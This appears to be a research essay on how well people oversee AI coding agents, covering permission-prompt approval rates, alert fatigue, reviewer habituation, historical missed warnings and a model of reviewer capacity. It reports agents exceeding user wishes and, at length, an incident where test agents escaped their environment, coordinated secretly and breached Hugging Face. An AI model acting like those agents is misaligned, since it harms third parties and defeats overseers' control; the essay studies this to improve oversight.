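| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

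The testers blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A tester reviewing everything the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for testers to catch too, perhaps because they looked less dangerous.

Testers also did worse in long sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything instantly will get through more prompts than someone who reads each one, which could make the decline look steeper than it is unless the command's position was random. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was.

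Even if every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, 83% would still have approved it. Tiredness during the session therefore explains only a small part of the misses, although testers may have brought habits from earlier work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, but it assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Since testers who saw the command early also missed it, the model gives only a lower bound on the dangers that get through.

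Anthropic didn't publish how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether long sessions made them worse at recognising danger or only less willing to refuse.

### How much the test setting matters

The testers had little to lose, because they were working in somebody else's test environment and may have assumed that no command could do real damage. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably check commands more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. They are described as professional testers in the article but as developers in a chart from Anthropic, so it is also unclear how many of them could recognise a dangerous command.

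Each tester also faced only one danger in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, and people tend to need stronger evidence before they report a danger when dangers are rare. The test can't separate the effect of rarity from the other three causes of alert fatigue, because the prompts were also numerous, probably repetitive and almost all harmless.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested people who met dangers much more often. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that it is forbidden.

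The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (92%). They blocked 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the share in Anthropic's test, although many of these dangers were harder to see. In the bell-curve model, raising their threshold for blocking by about one standard deviation, without changing their ability, would lower the share they block to 13.6%. Rarity could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could differences in the people, the commands or the stakes.

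A lack of information also explains some of what looks like carelessness. Another 20 volunteers saw the user's original restriction, the agent's earlier steps and a sentence describing what the action would do. They approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of harmless ones. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt. They were also somewhat more inclined to refuse, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. With only 20 people in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that many people will use better information if they get it.

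An attacker can also take over an agent and make it deceive its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when this happened.

### Is the automated check better than a careful person?

The 89% figure means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not give for this test, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of dangers. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

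In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. Users know what they meant, so human review should help most in cases like this. The test with paid testers couldn't measure that advantage well, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and the dangerous command didn't come from their requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier post that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

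Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for sessions with the automated check was 2.4%.

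These percentages would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. For example, if they flagged 10% of manual sessions and 30% of automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.63% of all manual sessions and 0.72% of all automated ones, making the automated figure the higher one. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have chosen differently from the rest.

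All of these results come from the company that sells the product, which used them to justify making the check the default. They are good evidence that the check beats people who click through prompts, because the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large for most of these problems to explain. They are much weaker evidence that it beats a trained reviewer with time to read and the authority to refuse.

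### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

Anthropic's usage figures show that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Users could be equally careful with both, because plans may be wrong more often. Suppose users notice 90% of the plans and prompts they would object to, and reject nothing else. They would reject 39% of plans if 43% were objectionable, and 3% of prompts if 3.3% were.

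That is quite plausible, because a plan covers a whole task and so gives the user many things to disagree with, including matters of taste. It is also in ordinary language, and rejecting it early may save hours of work. Most single commands, such as listing files or running a test, leave little to object to. The usage data can't show how careful people are, because nobody knows how many of the plans and commands deserved rejection. In the controlled test, every tester saw one command that deserved rejection, so its 13.6% is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%.

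The 97% approval rate also excludes commands that run without asking the user. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any script in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. If a user's rules approve 60 of every 100 commands and the user rejects 3% of the other 40, about 99 of the 100 will run.

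Writing such a rule can be sensible when a prompt is almost always harmless. But a rule written for a safe script also covers a dangerous one, and the user gets no further chance to notice the difference.

### Is growing trust in agents' code earned?

Developers also review code that agents have finished. A reviewer can approve a proposed change, ask for revisions or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. These people completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The table compares the earliest tenth of their reviews with the latest tenth.

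| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, they may have felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour the third, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose also wrote fewer comments.

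But reviewers have little reason to comment on code they are happy with, so more approvals would lead to fewer comments even if people looked just as closely. If reviewers comment only when they don't approve, they wrote 1.40 comments per review that didn't approve the change in the earliest tenth, and 1.37 in the latest. The rise in approvals could therefore explain almost the whole drop in comments. By the same calculation, words per such review fell by about 9%, which leaves only a little room for declining effort.

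In the same projects, the share of human-written changes that reviewers approved fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. This is good evidence that reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything, but it doesn't show that they were too lenient about agents. For example, developers may have started giving agents the easy work and leaving people the changes that are harder to get right.

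Approval may also have risen because the agents improved, since all four of the main ones were updated during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against this explanation. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and some reviewers had written as few as ten reviews, so the two are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would improve the code even if the agent stayed the same. The changes may have become easier even though their typical size didn't shrink.

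The data lack a measure of how good the code was. If 28% of the agents' changes were ready at first and 42% were ready later, a perfect reviewer's approval rate would have risen just as much. If the share of changes that were ready stayed at 28%, at least a third of those approved at the end weren't ready. Researchers could test this by having other people look for faults in a random sample of early and late approvals, without telling them which were which.

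A good track record justifies only limited trust when the failures that matter are rare. A reviewer who has seen 200 good changes in a row can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1.5% are bad. But that record is almost no evidence about whether one change in 1,000 would give an attacker access to the company.

### What people say about their own approvals

Approval prompts sometimes contain too little information for people to judge an agent's action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or exposing files, or of flaws that could let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these reports, and in 31 of those 105, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script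 contains. Even someone who read the prompt carefully would have to open the script to find out what it does.

In 80 of the 105 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. People can only report damage they know about, and they rarely report damage that an approval prompt prevented, so these figures don't measure how often review works. They do suggest that when human review is said to have failed, often nobody reviewed the action.

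Developers give several reasons for switching permission prompts off or approving them unread. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said that an agent defeats its purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that if a task were due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. A third interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, a third of those asked said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default.

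People probably overestimate how carefully they review agents' actions. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions and 48% said they read requests carefully. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a test in which 86% of people approved an obviously dangerous command, even allowing for the test's artificial setting.

Some of the inattention is deliberate and may be reasonable. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents in real time, perhaps because they gave them small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. They also used shortcuts, such as accepting code as correct because it passed its tests.

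Checking afterwards works much better for code than for actions. If an agent sends a password file to an outside server while fixing a bug, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the fix. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, but 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

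### Does caring about more risks make people more careful?

The survey by Wu and colleagues also covers several risks at once, which few sources do. Between 62% and 68% of the 203 developers were very or extremely concerned about each of five dangers, including leaked passwords, insecure code and unsafe commands. At least some of them must have worried about several of these, which fits the earlier evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry.

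Their concern didn't lead to consistently closer review. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more actions without close review may run into more problems, or notice their own bad habits, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that a team will review alerts better if it hears more frightening stories. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues did say that such stories had made them more cautious.

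*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to an experiment with several risks. In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The table shows how many of these seven actions the participants stopped under three arrangements.

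| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Seeing fewer prompts didn't lead people to block more actions. The second group saw fewer prompts than the first, but still saw all seven unrequested actions, which made up 70% of their prompts instead of 39%. They also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group. However, nobody in the study saw more than 18 prompts, far fewer than the number that wears down a developer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of cutting 200 alerts to 100.

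The third group did worst, mostly because they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, much like single-action bias, but Yan didn't measure this. A simpler, partial explanation is that people who strongly objected to one kind of action could forbid it in advance, so the remaining prompts went to people who minded less.

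Approving one of these actions wasn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other actions. Both block rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, perhaps because the prompts were in plain language and there were many more unrequested actions to notice.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code had a hidden fault in two tasks and visibly failed a test in two others. People found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

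Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. A visible failure may therefore make people more alert for a short time. The evidence is weak, since the 11 cases came from six people. The tasks also came in two rounds of three, and when the hidden fault came before the visible failure in a round, people fixed 39%, not far below the 50% they fixed right after one. If the effect is real, it is evidence against the worry that one alarming problem makes people miss the next. But the failures were ordinary bugs, and people finished one task before starting another, so they never had to divide their time between two problems.

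### The experiment that is still missing

These studies cover repetition, volume and how much a prompt explains. None of them varied both the number of alerts and how frightening they were, and no experiment on AI oversight seems to have done so. Anthropic's test comes closest on volume and Yan's on variety, but in both, reviewers answer one prompt at a time and never have to choose which of several dangers to investigate.

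A suitable experiment would hide the same dull danger, such as a wrong setting that exposes customer records, in four queues. Two would be short and two long, and in one of each pair the other alerts would be frightening rather than plain. Reviewers would have too little time to open every alert. If frightening alerts draw attention away from dull ones, reviewers should miss the wrong setting more often in the queues with frightening alerts, and the difference should be larger when the queues are long. If frightening alerts make reviewers more vigilant, they should miss it less often in those queues, at least when the queue is short.

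If reviewers caught the dull danger as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught theirs, the experiment would need about 630 people in each of its four groups, or roughly 2,500 in total, to detect a fall from 14% to 9%. Hiding several dull dangers in each queue would reduce that number, but reviewers would probably be more careful if danger were less rare. Researchers would also need to record which alerts people opened, because a frightening description can only affect someone who reads it, and most of the people who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's test may never have read it.

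## What do investigations of missed warnings show?

No experiment has tested how reviewers choose among many frightening alerts, but people in other jobs have faced that situation, and investigators have reconstructed what they did. Investigations can cover the effects of real fear, rank and deadlines, which laboratory studies mostly can't. Their main weakness is that investigators pick cases because something went wrong.

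Three cases are useful here: a refinery explosion in Wales in 1994, the terrorism warnings that US officials received before and after September 2001, and OpenAI's response in 2026 to signs that its agents were getting out of a test environment. The cases differ a lot in how many warnings there were, how vivid they were, who saw them and what those people did.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from one unit and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

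The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm even if they had split them perfectly, so they were clearly overloaded. The alarms also weren't vivid. HSE judged them poorly prioritised, which made urgent ones hard to pick out.

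HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive alarms as one of several causes. The control panel also gave operators no overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Someone had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

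With 20 alarms instead of 275, the operators could have read every one, but the panel would still have shown the valve as open. The explosion also followed about five hours of trouble. Shutting the unit down earlier was probably the best chance to prevent it, and the alarm count for the final 11 minutes doesn't show how busy the operators were when they could have done that. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. That is sensible, but this accident doesn't show what the number should be.

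### The summer before September 11

US officials also received many warnings in 2001, but over months instead of minutes. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the president's daily intelligence briefing carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between January 20 and September 10, or about one every six days. The August 6 article was the 36th that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States.

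These warnings were vivid, and senior officials acted on them. They put American forces in the Middle East on higher alert and moved warships out of port in Bahrain. They also worked with other governments to disrupt al-Qaeda cells, in an effort involving 20 countries. Nearly all of this took place abroad, because most of the specific threats pointed there and al-Qaeda had already attacked American embassies and a warship there. The Commission found that domestic security agencies never mobilised.

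Some of the warnings that now look most important were much duller. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about suspicious people taking flying lessons. The addressees included the managers of two relevant units at headquarters, who did not see it until after the attacks. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The CIA director heard about the arrest within days but told the Commission that he had seen no connection to al-Qaeda at the time.

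The Commission explains the missed warnings more by how agencies divided the work than by vivid threats abroad distracting officials from dull ones at home. Foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks on American interests abroad, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. Nobody had the job of looking for foreigners who would come to the United States to attack it. The president and his advisers couldn't have weighed the Phoenix memo against the threats to embassies, because the memo never reached them.

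Overload may have contributed at lower levels. The managers might have read the memo if they had received fewer documents, but the Commission's account doesn't establish this. The memo also didn't describe an imminent attack, so even someone who read it promptly might not have acted on it.

### Reading the threat list every day

After the September 11 attacks, senior officials began receiving a daily list of reported threats, known as the threat matrix. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that it was hard to overstate how much the constant threat reports affected officials' judgment. He quotes James Baker, another Justice Department lawyer, who compared reading the matrix to being stuck in a room with loud rock music and said that readers became paranoid. George Tenet, then CIA director, wrote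 in his memoir that nobody could have read what crossed his desk without being "scared to death".

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a steady stream of vivid risks. The officials' accounts are good evidence of how they felt but much weaker evidence about their judgment. They wrote years later, partly to explain decisions that many people had criticised. When they were reading the daily lists, they had also just lived through the attacks, which would have frightened them anyway. Nobody compared their decisions with those of similar officials who saw only a weekly or filtered summary.

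Government audits documented some effects on the FBI's work. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential threats, suspicious incidents and encounters with people on watchlists between July 2004 and November 2007, or nearly 90 a day. The overwhelming majority had no link to terrorism. An earlier audit found that the FBI used almost 2,200 fewer agents on traditional crime in 2004 than in 2000 and opened 45% fewer criminal cases.

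These figures are consistent with limited attention, since agents can't investigate terrorism leads and bank fraud at the same time. But they aren't evidence of poor judgment. The FBI deliberately made terrorism its top priority after 2001, and it would almost certainly have moved agents whether or not anyone read a daily list. Showing that it moved too many would require comparing the harm those agents prevented with the harm they would have prevented in their old jobs, which case counts don't measure.

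The officials recalled fear among a few senior people, while the audits covered how thousands of agents spent their time. Neither their memories nor the audits show that reading about more threats made an official worse at telling which were real.

### What OpenAI's staff saw in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of software hacking tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff first saw signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

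| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI describes no action |
| June 27 | A security tool reported that something was scanning the research network, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
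| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of an internal service under heavy use by agents, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed known flaws, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
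| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests the same day and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and learned that they had already been revoked.

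Few of these warnings looked like the start of an attack on another company. The first message an agent left for others, on May 12, was "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Scanning a network is also fairly ordinary for an agent whose task is to hack something. These dull signs of a serious danger were almost the reverse of what the threat matrix contained.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed warnings and failed to act on them. These are different failures, and in both the May and June cases the failure came after people had detected the behaviour. In late May, a team noticed it without an alert. On June 27, the tool raised an alert, and people investigated it, correctly worked out what the agents were doing and judged that the test could continue.

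The staff's findings also didn't reach everyone who needed them. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response on July 5 didn't know about the message board or realise how important the agents' messages were. Fortune (2026) had given a different account three weeks before the report came out, writing, based on a talk by OpenAI executives, that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, clearing the board was only a side effect of rebuilding the service. If the later account is right, leaders approved a restart without knowing what they had removed. Agents had a new message board running by July 8.

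### Were the responders overloaded?

OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of alerts staff received, the number of people on duty or the time they spent on each alert, so it can't show whether overload affected how the on-call staff handled alerts on June 27.

The evidence in the report fits overload less well than the evidence from Milford Haven does. The responders opened the alert and traced it to its source, which people with five seconds per alarm could not have done. Overload could still have made them hurry the last step and accept the first explanation that seemed good enough. To find out, an investigator would need to know what else was in the queue that day and whether staff treated similar alerts differently on quiet days.

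There was a lot of evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside researchers counted about 70,000 messages from 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned board. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all. But having a lot to read is different from receiving a lot of alerts. If anyone had thought to look, reading 50 messages at random might well have been enough to worry them.

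### Stopping after the repair

The response to the July 5 alert looks only somewhat like single-action bias. Staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests within two days, but they took at least six actions rather than one. They shut the service down, saved its storage for investigation, revoked credentials, blocked the routes that agents had used, restricted what agents could request and told the software's developer about the flaw.

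Most of these steps treated the problem as a software vulnerability. None dealt with why agents working on separate tasks had begun to cooperate, or whether they would try again. This is closer to how people searching images tend to look for more problems like the one they have already found.

A simpler explanation is that the leaders didn't know about the message board, and so had much less reason to ask what the agents had been telling one another. Relief after the repair might have made them less curious, but they could have made the same decision without it. The emails and meeting notes from July 5 to 7 might help to distinguish between these explanations. If someone proposed looking into the agents' behaviour and others answered that the problem was fixed, that would be evidence of the bias. OpenAI has not published these records.

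### Unclear categories, missing monitors and deadlines

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Someone responsible for security could have seen the hacking as normal for a hacking test. Given the same facts, someone responsible for alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would probably have worried more that the agents were secretly coordinating.

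The June 27 alert may have looked like one of the benign triggers that security analysts complain about, because the hacking test seemed to explain the scanning. On-call staff may have stopped investigating at that point. That would be reasonable for most alerts from a hacking test, but it fails when the test explains only part of the agents' behavior. Nothing about this test required the agents to pass one another notes.

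This explanation fits the record well, but most of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, and it is easier for a company to admit that its categories were unclear than that its managers made a bad decision. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review therefore doesn't cover the decisions of late May, June 27 or July 5.

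Gaps in monitoring are better documented. OpenAI already ran automated monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate should be treated with some caution. OpenAI says that during the investigation it used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitor behind the estimate had these improvements, it was tested on an incident its designers had already studied. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The missing monitors can explain why few warnings arrived between July 8 and July 19, but not why the test continued after June 27, by which time staff had found the message board. An extra alert would have helped only if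 the people who received it had decided differently.

Another possibility is that the company was in a hurry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. They worried nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

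The deadline could make the other problems worse, because on-call staff need stronger evidence to recommend a delay when it is unwelcome, even if they fully understand the danger. In signal detection terms, the deadline would raise their threshold for recommending a delay without reducing their ability to recognize danger. But the story doesn't connect the executives' reply to the people on call on June 27, so the reply's effect on that decision is a guess.

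There is good evidence for the missing monitors and the failure to pass information on. Unclear categories are a plausible reason for that failure, and deadline pressure is also a plausible factor. Overload and single-action bias may have played a part, but the published facts would look much the same if they hadn't.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. The monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

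The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. It is building tools to halt whole categories of test at once and working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

Under the 30-minute rule, a severe alert now stops the test unless somebody can show that it should continue, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts in a year, of which 2 are real, and staff clear 80% of the false ones in time. They will pause about 20 times for false alerts and twice for real dangers. If they never clear a real danger by mistake, the rule is worthwhile when preventing one incident is worth more than about 11 pauses. Preventing a break-in at another company is easily worth more than that.

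The rule might have made a large difference on July 19. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A pause at 12:33 would have come before both, but it would have required the alert to count as severe and staff to have the tools to pause the right tests.

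It is less clear that the 30-minute rule would have stopped the test on June 27. That alert came from a security tool that detected network scanning, whereas OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning. Someone would also have had to class the alert as severe, and staff might have called it false because they had found an innocent-looking explanation within a hacking test. The new escalation rules would probably help more if they make unauthorised communication between agents a reason to escalate in any test. OpenAI lists such communication among the behaviours the rules should cover.

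The rule could also become less effective over time. If 20 of every 22 pauses turn out to be unnecessary, staff may start to accept weaker evidence that an alert is false, or managers may narrow the definition of "severe". OpenAI could detect this by publishing, or at least tracking, how many severe alerts staff clear within 30 minutes and how often those decisions turn out to be wrong.

### Knowing how the story ends

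Investigators know which warning mattered, but the people on duty had to find it among all the others. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged this problem by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is always clear after the event and ambiguous before it.

Knowing the outcome can change how people judge a decision about precautions. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Among those who didn't know what would happen, 24% thought the precautions were worthwhile. Others were told that the city had not taken the precautions and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight didn't remove the effect.

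Hindsight also affects which cases get an investigation. Suppose staff at a company look into 500 alerts a year that resemble the June 27 one, let the activity continue every time, and one of these leads to a breach. Investigators will find that staff saw a warning and let the activity continue. If each pause would have caused 1 unit of loss, letting all 500 continue was the better policy if the breach caused 200 units, but pausing every time would have been better if it caused 2,000. An investigator who looks only at the breach can't tell whether there were 499 similar alerts or none.

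The same caution applies to the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives. Hindsight affected which emails reporters later chose to cover, though not what the two employees wrote, since they gave their warning before the incident. Other employees may have warned executives about harms that never happened.

This doesn't excuse every decision. The responders on June 27 already knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, and pausing one test for a day would probably have been a small loss. OpenAI seems unsure how far to criticise itself. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post published the same day it used "should" instead of "could".

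OpenAI could reduce the effect of hindsight by using records it presumably still has. It could take every alert its security staff investigated in June, remove anything that reveals what happened later, and ask experienced responders from outside the company which alerts they would have escalated. Responders who haven't read about the incident may be hard to find by now, but the company could instead change enough details to disguise it. If most of the responders escalated the June 27 alert but few of the other alerts, the on-call staff made a mistake they could have avoided at the time. If the responders escalated it no more often than the rest, the staff probably judged about as well as anyone could have with the information they had.

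## How many alerts should reach a person?

Sending people more alerts, a natural response to an incident like OpenAI's, gives them more chances to catch a danger. But past some point it can let more danger through, because reviewers have limited time and get tired, and harmless alerts use up attention that dangerous ones need. That point depends on how quickly review gets worse as alerts increase and how well an automated system can pick out the alerts worth sending.

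### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, gives a simple model of this. An automated guard scores each action that an agent proposes, then either allows it or escalates it to a person. The chance that the person correctly reviews the action at position *l* in the queue is

*r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))*

Here *C* is the number of reviews a person can do before their chance of catching a danger starts to fall, *slope* is the drop in that chance with each further review, and *r_min* is the lowest it can go. Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and an *r_min* of 0.2. With a *C* of 25, the chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Ten extra harmless alerts ahead of a danger at position 30 would move it to position 40 and lower the chance of catching it from 90% to 70%.

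Suppose the guard flags 200 actions, 4 of them dangerous. A person who reviews all 200 in random order has an average 38% chance of catching each dangerous one, so they catch about 1.5 of the 4. If the guard sends only the 20 actions it ranks highest, and these include 3 of the dangerous ones, the person catches all 3. The fourth goes ahead without review, but the person catches about twice as many dangerous actions while reviewing a tenth as many actions.

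If the ranking is poor and the top 20 alerts include only one danger, the person catches only that one and would have done better to review everything. The table compares a good ranking with one that is no better than chance. The numbers of dangers under the good ranking are assumptions, and the person reviews the alerts they receive in random order.

| Actions sent to the person | Dangers among them (good ranking) | Caught | Dangers among them (useless ranking) | Caught |
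|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

With the useless ranking, sending more actions to the reviewer always helps, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangers. In this model, extra review can do harm only if the reviewer tires and the guard's ranking helps identify which actions to leave out.

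The extra alerts also do harm only if they are reviewed before the dangerous ones. A person who reviewed all 200 actions in order of the good ranking would catch the 3 dangerous actions in the top 20 while still fresh, and would have about a 50% chance of catching the fourth. They would catch 3.5 on average, compared with 3 if they stopped after 20. A developer whose agent asks about one action at a time can't rank them first, but a team with a queue can. At ten minutes each, though, the last 180 reviews would take 30 hours and add only about 0.5 to the average catch, most of it in the first five hours.

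### Why the paper's best rate is so high

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, changing how many the guard escalated, and found that escalating everything was never the safest choice.

| Reviews before quality falls (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
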